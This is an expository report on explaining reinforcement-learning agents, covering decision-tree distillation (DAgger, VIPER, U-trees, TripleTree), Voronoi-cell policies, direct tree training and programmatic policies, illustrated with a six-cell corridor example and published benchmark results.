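# Three ways to explain reinforcement learning agents: fitting a simpler model, inducing logical rules, and inferring rewards or policies

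## What there is to explain in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error what to do. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a road junction or a robot's workspace, and after some of its actions it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible, without showing it the right actions. Such agents have beaten human players at Go, chess and poker. Most of them store what they have learned as a large set of numerical weights in a neural network, and a person can learn almost nothing from those weights about what the agent will do or why.

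An explanation is an account of the agent's behaviour that a person can follow. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, argues that explanations are needed because some of what matters once an agent is in use, such as coping with conditions that differ from those in training, is hard or impossible to express as a reward. An agent can therefore score highly and still be unfit for its job. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, from January 2017, gave a further reason, suggesting that sufficiently transparent reinforcement learners might give humans practical ways to oversee highly capable machines.

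### States, actions and returns

Researchers model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$ and picks an *action* $a$. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a *reward* $r$, which is often zero. The probabilities of moving to each new state, called *transition* probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

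Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, and the *return* of an episode is the discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A *policy* $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

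$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

If the policy chooses the first action as well, the expected return is the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$. Some training methods learn action values, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Others learn a policy directly, often along with a value function. An explainer may therefore be able to work on both what the agent does and how good it estimates each option to be.

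### A corridor with a key

Take a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5 from left to right. A key lies in cell 0, and the agent picks it up on entering. A locked door stands between cells 4 and 5, and only an agent with the key can pass. The agent starts in cell 2 without the key and can move left or right. A move into the end wall or the locked door leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 pays 1 and ends the episode, every other move pays nothing, and the discount is 0.9. (Researchers use livelier versions of the same puzzle. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* describes one in which the agent must collect a key to open a door and can jump to dodge enemies.)

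The best policy is to go left until the agent has the key, then right. The agent reaches the key in two moves and cell 5 in five more. The reward comes on the seventh move and is discounted six times, so the return is $0.9^6$, about 0.53.

The state has to include the key as well as the cell number, because the agent should go left on its first visit to cell 2 and right on its second. An account that mentions only the agent's position must be wrong about at least one of these visits.

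Since the agent cannot stand in cell 0 without the key, nine states call for a decision. These are their action values under the best policy:

| State | Value of left | Value of right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 1, no key | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Cell 2, no key | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Cell 3, no key | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Cell 4, no key | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Cell 0, key | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cell 1, key | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Cell 2, key | 0.66 | 0.81 |
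| Cell 3, key | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Cell 4, key | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The gap between the two columns is how much value the agent loses by making one wrong move and then playing perfectly. In cell 2 without the key, stepping right wastes two moves, one out and one back, and lowers the value from 0.53 to 0.43. In cell 4 without the key, the door blocks the step, so the agent wastes only one move.

### Readable agents and explanations made afterwards

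An agent with only nine states is a table that anyone can read. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that large or continuous state spaces make it impossible to store a policy or its action values exactly, so many methods approximate them with a neural network. Someone who wants to understand the agent can either train it in a readable form from the start, such as a short set of rules, or keep the network and explain it afterwards.

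Many authors treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2021) distinguishes them. In its terms, interpretability is a passive property of a model that is readable by itself, while explainability is active work on a trained model, usually through a stand-in for it. Other surveys make roughly the same distinction with the terms "intrinsic" and "post-hoc".

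Whether a person can understand a model depends on its size and inputs as well as its type. Glanois and colleagues call a model simulatable if a person can work through it, and decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations makes intuitive sense. A decision tree sorts states through a series of tests until it reaches an action. Nobody can simulate an enormously deep tree, even though people usually consider trees readable, while a network with a handful of hidden units may be manageable. Even a tiny tree is not decomposable if its tests use elaborately engineered features.

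The two approaches differ in the kind of error each allows. An explanation built afterwards can be clear and still be wrong about the agent, whereas someone who reads a readable agent is reading the agent itself. Milani and colleagues grant that stand-in models can perform reasonably well and match the original closely, but note that the reader still sees only an approximation. The usual measure of the match is *fidelity*, the share of states, under a stated distribution, in which the stand-in model and the agent choose the same action.

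The distinction between learning a readable policy directly and fitting a readable approximation to an opaque one is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Milani and colleagues classify a method by Silva and colleagues as readable from the start, but it first trains a "soft" decision tree, which uses smooth functions instead of yes-or-no tests, and then hardens the tests, losing some performance. The hard tree that people read is therefore an approximation of the soft tree that was trained. The distinction is still clear enough to count works by. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a later review with the same main title as the 2022 one, found 88 works that aim at a readable policy. In 54 of them the agent learns such a policy directly, and the other 34 fit a readable approximation to an opaque policy.

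### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a prediction

Many methods for explaining machine learning were developed for supervised learning, where a model predicts a label for an input. Bekkemoen notes that in reinforcement learning, feedback may come long after the action that caused it, each action has consequences beyond the next moment, and observations are not independent of one another. All three differences cause problems even in the corridor.

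An explanation of an agent has to account for delay. In cell 2, the agent goes left, although the only reward in the corridor lies to the right. An explanation in the supervised style would correctly name the missing key as the part of the state that drove this choice, but it wouldn't explain why the agent walks away from the reward. That requires knowing about the door, which the agent won't touch until its seventh move.

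An explanation also depends on which states are examined, and the agent's own choices determine which states it visits. An agent with the best policy never stands in cell 3 or cell 4 without the key, so a recording of its episodes only repeats the same seven decisions. A defective agent that would run at the locked door if it were in cell 4 without the key leaves an identical recording. Milani and colleagues warn more generally that a stand-in that learns from example runs is based only on the states in those runs and may fail in new states.

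An agent's error can also change which states it reaches next, whereas an image classifier that copies another on eight pictures out of nine only disagrees with it on the ninth. Suppose two copies of the best policy are each wrong in one of the nine states. The first goes right in cell 4 without the key, but it never reaches that state, so it collects the full return of 0.53. The second goes right in cell 2 without the key. It correctly turns back left in cell 3, then goes right again in cell 2, and moves back and forth between the two cells forever with a return of zero. Both copies have a fidelity of 8/9 if all nine states count equally. If only the states on the agent's actual path count, the first copy scores 7/7 and the second still scores 6/7.

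For these reasons, it isn't obvious what an explanation should explain. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), a paper on turning trained agents into readable ones, stresses that an agent learns a behaviour and not only a way to select single actions. Saulières distinguishes three possible targets: the whole policy, a particular sequence of moves, and a particular action. Only 13 of the more than 250 papers in the review address sequences, which is a little odd given that sequences are what make the problem different.

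### Three forms of explanation

One way to organise the methods is by what the explainer has to start with.

*Projection* starts with a trained agent that the explainer can query by giving it a state and getting back an action or a set of action values. The explainer chooses a *function class*, the set of functions that may serve as explanations, such as all decision trees of depth four. The explainer then finds the function in this class that is closest to the agent's policy or value function. This function is the *fitted model*.

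*Rule induction* starts from recorded decisions and a vocabulary of *predicates*, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of objects, such as holding(key). A program then searches for logical rules that use these predicates and reproduce the decisions. For example, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) applies an existing rule learner, ILASP, to an agent's behaviour. Together with the background knowledge, the rules must entail a set of positive examples and none of the negative ones.

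*Inference from behaviour* explains an agent from a record of what it did, without requiring access to the agent itself. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function, which takes assumptions about how the environment works and how competently the agent pursues its reward. Other methods infer a policy.

| Form | What goes in | What comes out | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | An agent to query, a distribution of states, a function class | A tree, program or formula | What does the agent do, in a form short enough to follow? |
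| Rule induction | Recorded decisions, background knowledge, predicates | Logical rules, sometimes with new predicates | Under which nameable conditions does the agent take an action? |
| Inference from behaviour | Recorded behaviour, assumptions about agent and environment | A reward function or a policy | What does the agent seem to pursue, or what policy does it seem to follow? |

In the corridor, projection onto very small trees yields a single test. If the agent has the key, it goes right; otherwise, it goes left. Rule induction expresses the same policy as two rules, one for holding(key) and one for its absence. Neither result includes the door or the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, which would explain the detour. It might equally infer a reward of 2 for entering cell 5, or a small extra reward for picking up the key, because the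 best policy is the same in each case.

The three approaches overlap. One can rewrite a decision tree as a list of rules, so projection and rule induction may produce the same explanation by different methods. Milani and colleagues describe fitting stand-in models as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's choices, and inferring a policy from recordings is imitation too. The two differ in whether the explainer can query the agent. With a live agent, the explainer can test what it does in cell 4 without the key, but with recordings alone nobody can. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* falls between the two, because it aims at a readable policy, as projection does, but can work from a fixed set of recorded runs without querying the agent again.

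### How published surveys divide the field

The surveys divide the field differently. Saulières notes that there is no consensus on a taxonomy and proposes another.

Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the agent that they explain. Their *feature importance* category covers the immediate context of single actions, *learning process and MDP* covers training experience and the components of the decision process, and *policy-level* covers long-term behaviour. They put trees and programs under feature importance because a reader can see the tests behind each action. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the categories overlap, and give the example of a policy written as a program, which also describes long-term behaviour. The corridor example supports their objection, because the rule "right with the key, left without it"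 gives the feature that matters for each action and is also the entire policy.

Qing and colleagues instead propose four targets of explanation: the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. Glanois and colleagues look for readability in the inputs, the models of transitions and preferences, and the decision-making. In their scheme, fitted models and rules concern decision-making, the predicates in the rules belong to the inputs, and an inferred reward is a model of preferences. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) divides methods by timing into policies that are readable by design, training algorithms with a built-in explanation component, and insights drawn from a finished policy. Fitting a simpler model belongs only to the last group. Rule induction can belong to the first or the last, depending on whether the rules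 are the agent or describe one.

Research is spread unevenly across these forms. Many works use projection. Decision trees account for 17 of the 34 works on stand-in models that Saulières counted, and one of the works on programs alternates between improving a neural policy and projecting it into the space of policies that a program can express. Logical rules are also common, but mostly as the agent's own policy, which is how eight works use them. Only two works in the count, which stops at 2024, extract rules from a trained agent, and both attach actions or linear models to regions of the state space without any logic over named objects.

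The classification by Milani and colleagues has no category for inverse reinforcement learning, although it includes one paper, under reward decomposition, that infers an expert's reward. This is probably because they included only papers whose authors state explainability as a goal, and much of the work on inferring rewards was meant to teach machines from demonstrations.

Much of the field falls outside all three forms. The largest omission is the saliency map, an overlay on the agent's input image that marks the regions that mattered for a decision. Greydanus and colleagues make one by blurring a small patch of the image, measuring how much the agent's output changes, and repeating this across the image. Saulières counted 32 works on saliency maps. For the corridor, such a map would presumably highlight the key, which helps but doesn't show whether the key sends the agent left or right.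 Milani and colleagues consider saliency maps insufficient because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective, and they note that many papers make up a story about the agent after looking at the map. Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raise the same worry about agents that play the video game Pong, where the maps suggest sensible reasons for the moves but many such explanations are not faithful to the agent. Scores that rate each input feature's influence on an action also don't show which way the feature pushes the agent, at least when the score is all one gets.

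Example summaries, which show a person a few selected clips of the agent acting, are also outside this report's scope. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Dan Amir and Ofra Amir selects clips by the importance of a state, $\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, and includes some of the moves before and after it. In the table above, the most important state in the corridor is cell 4 with the key, where the gap is 0.19. The start, where the agent moves away from the reward, ranks sixth of nine with a gap of 0.10. A viewer shown only one short clip would see an agent with a key walk through a door, and would have to guess the rest of the policy.

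Other methods address questions that the three forms do not. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts before training, so that each action value is a sum over those parts and a person can see which trade-off decided a choice. Gottesman and colleagues look for the training experiences whose removal would most change the agent's value estimates. These experiences help explain how the agent came to be as it is, and a fitted tree, a set of rules or an inferred reward would not show which ones they were.

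## Fitting a decision tree to a trained agent

Half of the stand-in models that Saulières counted are decision trees. Each *node* of a tree is either a test or a *leaf*, which holds an action. Fitting a tree to an agent is a projection, which depends on four choices.

The explainer decides what to project. Usually this is the policy, but it can also be the action values, or the dynamics, meaning how the state changes as the agent acts. The explainer then picks a function class, here trees up to some size, though programs and formulas serve as well. A projection also needs a measure of distance, such as 1 where the tree and the agent choose different actions and 0 where they agree. Finally, it needs a distribution of states over which to average that distance. The fitted model is

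$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\left[\, D\big(f(s), g(s)\big) \,\right]$$

where $g$ is the policy or value function of the agent, $\mathcal{F}$ the function class, $D$ the distance and $d$ the distribution of states. With the 0-or-1 distance, the function that minimises this average is the one with the highest fidelity.

In practice the minimum is only approximate. The standard tree-growing algorithm, CART, adds one test at a time. It chooses the test that best sorts the examples into uniform groups and never changes earlier tests.

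### How small errors compound

The choice of distribution $d$ causes the most trouble. The obvious method is to record the agent's states and actions and fit a tree to these pairs, which makes $d$ the distribution of states that the agent visits. Once the tree is in control, though, the states it visits depend on its own actions rather than the agent's.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, work out how much loss this can cause. Suppose a copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. One error may take the copy to a state that the expert never enters, where the recordings offer no guidance, and it may keep erring until the episode ends. A longer episode gives more chances for a first error and leaves more steps for further errors. If the loss at each step is at most 1,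 the extra loss over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which allows a failure at every step rather than the single mistake one would hope for. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of $T$.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert and fit a first copy to its choices.
2. Let the copy act, and note the states it reaches.
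3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and fit a new copy to the whole set.
5. Repeat, and keep the copy that does best in validation.

The data come to cover the states that the copies reach, including the awkward ones. Because of step 3, DAgger needs a live agent to query, and recordings alone are not enough.

The guaranteed limit on lost reward, compared with the expert, improves to about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now measured on the states the copies visit and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the limit grows only in proportion to $T$. When one wrong action forfeits the reward for the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better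 than before.

Two games show the effect. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to imitate a human driver on a track that floats in space. Training on more of the driver's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because all the laps were alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. Controllers fitted to its recordings often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the planner had never been in.

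Disturbing the agent is another way to obtain such states. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) used noisy runs of an agent that balances a pendulum, so that the data included recoveries an optimal agent would never need to make. This is simpler than DAgger, but random disturbances may not lead to the same states as the tree's mistakes.

### VIPER

DAgger gives every disagreement with the trained agent the same weight. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses an artificial example to show how this can favor a bad copy. The states lie in a row. Stepping down from one state near the left end leads to a reward of $T$, and the right end has a reward that is smaller by a constant less than 1. The best policy walks left and steps down at that one state. A copy that always goes left agrees with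 the best policy everywhere on that policy's path except at that state, but it receives no reward. A copy that always goes right receives nearly $T$, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere and so has a lower share of matching actions.

Bastani and colleagues therefore measure distance by what a disagreement costs. If the copy $\hat\pi$ acts in state $s$ and the agent takes over afterwards, the loss is

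$$\ell(s, \hat\pi) = V(s) - Q\big(s, \hat\pi(s)\big)$$

Added up over the states that the copy visits, these losses equal exactly the return that the copy gives up compared with the agent.

Their algorithm, VIPER, builds this idea into DAgger. In each round it

1. runs the latest tree (in the first round, the agent itself) and collects the states it visits,
2. labels each state with the agent's action and adds it to the data,
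3. draws a new sample from all the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$,
4. grows a tree on that sample with CART.

After the last round, VIPER returns the best tree by cross-validation. The weight in step 3 is how much the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action in that state. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the quantity the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses to choose video clips. The weight depends only on the state, so VIPER can apply it by resampling and leave CART unchanged. For agents trained without action values, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to each action. Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for the weighted version of DAgger, but the proof needs a convex loss, which trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees.

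In the Atari game Pong, the original network played from the screen image and won every round, for a score of 21. The trees instead received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. VIPER matched the network's score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459.

These trees were meant more for verification than for reading. A tree divides the state space into boxes, each with one simple action rule, which existing solvers can analyze. In a toy version of Pong, where the player only has to keep the ball in play, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that earned a perfect score, as the original network did. But a solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Adding a single test at the top of the tree fixed this, as did lengthening the paddle by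 one unit. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

On cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, a tree with one test and two leaves scored the full 200 points. The solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics.

The flaw in the toy Pong tree also matters for explanation, because the original network did not have it. The tree earned a perfect score but still differed from the agent in a way that could lose the game. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not know whether the network had other flaws. The later proof applies only to the repaired tree, so it guarantees nothing about the network.

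VIPER's trees are not always small. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read, and its reward was 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes fitted trees step by step and records the reward after each cut.

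### Trees fitted to action values

A tree of actions shows what the agent does in a state but not how much better it rates that action than the alternatives. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) instead fits a separate tree to the values of each action. Each leaf holds a linear formula that computes the action's value from the state's features. The trees learn from a stream of data while the trained agent plays. The algorithm first uses new data to adjust the formula in the leaf where they fall. When this stops helping, it splits the leaf with the test that leaves the least variation in value on either side.

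The fitted tree divides the possible states into regions and gives the value of each action in each region. In Mountain Car, for example, an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of the right-hand hill. In one region, the car is rolling very slowly up the left slope, and pushing right has the highest value. In another, it is climbing the same slope faster, and pushing left is better because the car gains more height for the final run.

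Liu and colleagues compared their trees with standard ones fitted to the agent's entire training history. The table gives their results for Mountain Car. The agent itself scored −126, and a score of −200 means the car never reached the top.

| Fitted model | Mean error in action values | Leaves | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M5, linear leaves | 0.18 | 240 | −179 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.27 | 780 | −200 |
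| CART | 0.28 | 1,772 | −157 |
| Linear model U-tree, training history | 0.47 | 621 | −155 |
| Linear model U-tree, live play | 0.48 | 453 | −150 |

The tree that fits the agent's values most closely is one of the worst drivers, while the best driver has the loosest fit. (The last row's error comes from different test data, so only its score is strictly comparable.) Liu and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of states in the training history. It includes many of the agent's early mistakes, which the standard methods weight as heavily as its later, better play, whereas U-trees give more weight to recent data. In cart-pole, the standard trees often chose badly at critical moments, such as when the pole was tipping fast.

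Fitting a tree to an agent's values can also go wrong because the agent picks the action with the highest value, and the gap between the best and second-best actions may be much smaller than the spread of values across states. A tree can capture the large differences between states and still pick the wrong action.

### Adding value and movement to the tree

Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TripleTree*, avoid choosing between policy, values and dynamics by fitting one tree to all three. Their method needs only a recording of states, actions and rewards. From it they compute, for every step, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed and the change in the state. A good split is one that makes the groups on either side more uniform in all three respects:

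$$\text{score} = \theta_A \frac{\Delta_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{\Delta_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{\Delta_D}{I_D}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much the split reduces the variability of actions ($A$), values ($V$) and state changes ($D$), and $I$ is the variability in the whole recording. The weights $\theta$ set the relative importance of the three. With all the weight on actions, the result is an ordinary policy tree. The algorithm then counts how often the agent moves from each leaf to each other leaf and measures how long it stays in each one.

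In the corridor, a TripleTree that splits only on whether the agent has the key would have two leaves. The no-key leaf gives the action "go left", a value of about 0.56, and a certain move to the key leaf after two steps. The key leaf gives the action "go right" and the end of the episode after five steps. A policy tree with the same split would give only the two actions. The TripleTree's extra entries show that going left leads to the key, which explains the part of the behaviour that puzzles an onlooker.

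Weighting actions, values and state changes equally makes a tree somewhat less accurate on each than a tree specialised for it. On a small driving task with trees of up to 200 leaves, the equally weighted tree came close to the specialised trees on actions and state changes but did noticeably worse on values.

Bewley and Lawry also applied the method to a well-performing agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The tree had 450 leaves, too many to read directly, so they plotted the leaves as coloured maps and traced likely paths between them. The task is symmetric between left and right, but the agent behaved differently on each side. When it approached from the right, it took a wider curve and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground into position. When it was tilted to the right, it tended to overshoot as it straightened up. These problems were not visible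 in the agent's high average score, and they would have been hard to spot in an ordinary policy tree, which doesn't record value or movement.

### Regions around reference points

A tree divides the state space by testing single features, while *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* divides it by distance to a set of reference points. Each state belongs to its nearest point, and the states that share a point form a Voronoi cell. Each cell has its own linear formula for the action, so the method suits tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push.

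The algorithm starts with one cell and fits its formula to 100 recorded episodes. In each later round, it takes the states far enough from their reference point and uses the agent's *critic*, the network that estimates action values, to rate the formula's action in each. It then groups the lowest-rated states into clusters, makes the cluster centres new reference points, and refits. To test the critic's contribution, the researchers also ran a version that picks new reference points at random.

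| Task | Agent's return | Return, critic-guided | Cells | Return, random | Cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

On the first three tasks, using the critic mainly reduces the number of cells and does less to raise the return. Random placement earns about the same return but needs roughly two to three times as many formulas. On the walker, both versions perform far worse than the agent.

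One run on Mountain Car used only three cells, so a person can follow it on paper. Near the bottom of the valley, the force is $-1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$, where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity. For a car at rest at $x = -0.573$, this gives about −0.5, a push to the left. If the car is moving right at that position faster than about 0.013, the force is positive and speeds it up. The cell on the left slope turns the car around, and the cell on the right slope pushes it right with a force of 1.

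Two features of the design may explain the weaker results. First, all the data come from the agent's own episodes, so there are no labels for the states that the formulas reach through their own errors. DAgger was designed to solve this problem. Second, the algorithm ranks states by the value of the formula's action alone, whereas VIPER weights them by a difference between values. If every action from a state leads to a poor return, the algorithm therefore treats the formula as failing there, even if it copies the agent perfectly. The cells are also hard to interpret. "Nearest to this point" is easy to grasp in two dimensions, but the walker's state has 24, and the researchers concede that the boundaries may be too complex to give any insight.

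### Training the tree directly

All these methods fit the tree to the agent's policy. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues argue that this is a mistake if the aim is a good small tree, because an unconstrained agent may follow a policy that no small tree can match. A tree that imitates this policy poorly may perform much worse than the best small tree.

This method turns building the tree into a reinforcement learning problem. The learner sees only a lower and an upper bound on each feature of the state, and these bounds initially give no information. It can take an ordinary action, or it can compare one feature with a threshold, which tightens a bound but incurs a small penalty. The bounds reset after each ordinary action. In the corridor, a learner would check whether the agent holds the key, then go right or left depending on the result. Checking position as well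 would add a penalty without improving the choice.

Any policy that depends only on the bounds is a decision tree, with the questions as its tests and the ordinary actions as its leaves. A neural network can therefore learn the policy, and a short procedure then converts it into an exactly equivalent tree. During training, a second network that takes the full state as input helps estimate values but does not choose actions.

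Topin and colleagues compared the approach with VIPER on a road with three lanes. Lane one gives 10% less reward per unit of distance, and the other two have potholes that each subtract 5 from the reward. An expert avoids the potholes by weaving between lanes two and three. A shallow tree can't store all the pothole positions, so one that imitates the expert keeps driving into them, while one trained directly stays in lane one. The researchers designed the road to bring out this difference. On a less contrived production task, both methods achieved the same return, but the directly trained trees were about 4 levels deep and VIPER's were about 6.

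*SPOT* (2025), a later work on optimising trees directly, calls the difference between the best readable policy and the black-box agent's behaviour an "imitation gap", and warns that imitating the agent can be counterproductive. That warning is right for someone who wants a controller, but irrelevant to someone who wants to understand an agent already in use. The lane-one tree, for example, drives sensibly but misdescribes the agent that weaves. Topin and colleagues criticise VIPER because its trees reproduce needless intricacies of the expert, but an explanation of the expert should include those intricacies.

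### A tree that tests only position

In the corridor, suppose the explainer can record the cell number but not whether the agent holds the key. The agent visits seven states in an episode, and a tree that uses only position can match the agent's action in at most five of them, which it does by always going right.

| Visited state | Agent's action | "Always right" agrees | VIPER's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
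| Cell 2, no key | Left | No | 0.10 |
| Cell 1, no key | Left | No | 0.11 |
| Cell 0, key | Right | Yes | 0.07 |
| Cell 1, key | Right | Yes | 0.14 |
| Cell 2, key | Right | Yes | 0.15 |
| Cell 3, key | Right | Yes | 0.17 |
| Cell 4, key | Right | Yes | 0.19 |

Fidelity is 5/7, or 71%. VIPER's weighting raises it to 77%. The return is zero because an agent following the tree walks from cell 2 to the locked door and pushes against it forever.

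If we project the action values, the best position-only estimate is the average value in each cell. This estimate is off by only 0.05 on average over the seven visited states, and it also favours right in every cell.

VIPER's weights fail here because each one prices a single wrong move followed by perfect play, and this tree never stops making wrong moves. The true cost appears only on the tree's own path, through cells 2, 3 and 4 without the key, where it never agrees with the agent. The losses there are 0.101, then 0.091, then 0.043 at every step from then on. Discounted and added up, they come to

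$$0.101 + 0.9 \times 0.091 + 0.81 \times \frac{0.043}{1 - 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

which is the agent's entire return.

DAgger would reveal the failure immediately but couldn't fix it, because a tree that tests only position can't go left on one visit to cell 2 and right on the next. A policy that chose left or right at random in every cell would match the agent only half the time, but it would eventually reach the key and then go through the door, so it would earn more than the tree with the highest fidelity. Once the explainer records whether the agent has the key, a tree with that single test matches the agent in every state and earns the full return.

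So an explainer has to measure fidelity and return separately. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) fits a 100-leaf tree that picks the same action as a power-grid agent in 78.3% of test states. In the corridor, a tree with similar agreement, 77%, earns nothing. The power-grid tree's agreement rises to 99.9% when a match among the top three actions counts, so many of the misses may be harmless, but the only way to find out is to run the tree on the grid. A matching return wouldn't be enough either, since two policies can earn the same reward in different ways.

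The choice of input features limits every projection. In the pendulum work, the agent's decision boundary ran diagonally across the features, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase of many small steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* added a hand-made feature for how urgently the pole needs correcting, and a tree of depth 7 was then enough. VIPER's Pong tree also needed someone to convert the screen image into positions and speeds first. When Liu and colleagues fitted trees to the raw screen of the game Flappy Bird, each test used a single pixel, so the trees could show a reader only which pixels mattered.

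## Fitting a program, a formula or a state machine

A tree with a fixed action in each leaf can only approximate a smooth rule in steps. Suppose a controller pushes back with force $2s$ when the system is off target by $s$, for $s$ between −1 and 1. A tree needs 20 leaves to stay within 0.1 of this rule, while a formula needs only one number, the coefficient 2. Programs and formulas can add and multiply features. The trees of the previous section use only the current state, but a program can also look up earlier observations, and a state machine can keep track of what has happened.

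These richer function classes are harder to search. CART can choose one test at a time, but changing one symbol in a program may change its behaviour on every input, and no symbol lies halfway between a plus sign and a multiplication sign. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, count this discrete, non-differentiable search among the main obstacles to learning policies as programs. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with the length of a formula, as Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *S-REINFORCE*. Ten symbols make ten billion strings of length ten, though most are not valid formulas.

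### Programs that imitate a driving agent

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) make the search for a program manageable in two ways. A person restricts the program's form in advance, and a trained neural agent guides the search within those limits.

Their policy language has constants, arithmetic, conditions and two operations on past observations. "Peek" reads one earlier observation, and "fold" combines several, for example by adding them up. A *sketch* is a grammar that permits only some of the programs in the language. For the car-racing simulator TORCS, the sketch permits programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering that reacts to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. The sketch does not specify which sensors to use, when to switch or any of the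 numbers.

The search then runs as follows:

1. Train a neural agent, record it for a lap, and find several programs that imitate it closely. Start with the one that earns the most reward.
2. Drive with the current program, and ask the agent what it would have done in each situation.
3. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune their numbers. Keep the program whose actions are closest to the agent's on all the data so far.
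4. Repeat until the reward stops improving.

Step 2 comes from DAgger. Imitating an agent is easier than maximising reward directly, because the difference between the program's actions and the agent's can be measured at every moment, while the program's reward depends on the whole lap and can change erratically from one program to the next.

One program that this search found controls the accelerator with only two of the car's 29 sensors, engine speed $r$ and position on the track:

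$$a_t = 3.97\,e_t + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4} e_{t-i} + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t), \qquad e_t = \text{target} - r_t$$

The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. At a steady engine speed of 0.40, a centred car therefore gets an acceleration of about 0.16, and a car off the centre line gets none.

Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives lap times on two tracks.

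| Version | Speedway | Aalborg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural agent | 54.3 s | 109.7 s |
| Program, full method | 61.6 s | 158.9 s |
| Program without conditions | 61.6 s | 165.1 s |
| No neural agent to imitate | 127.1 s | No lap |
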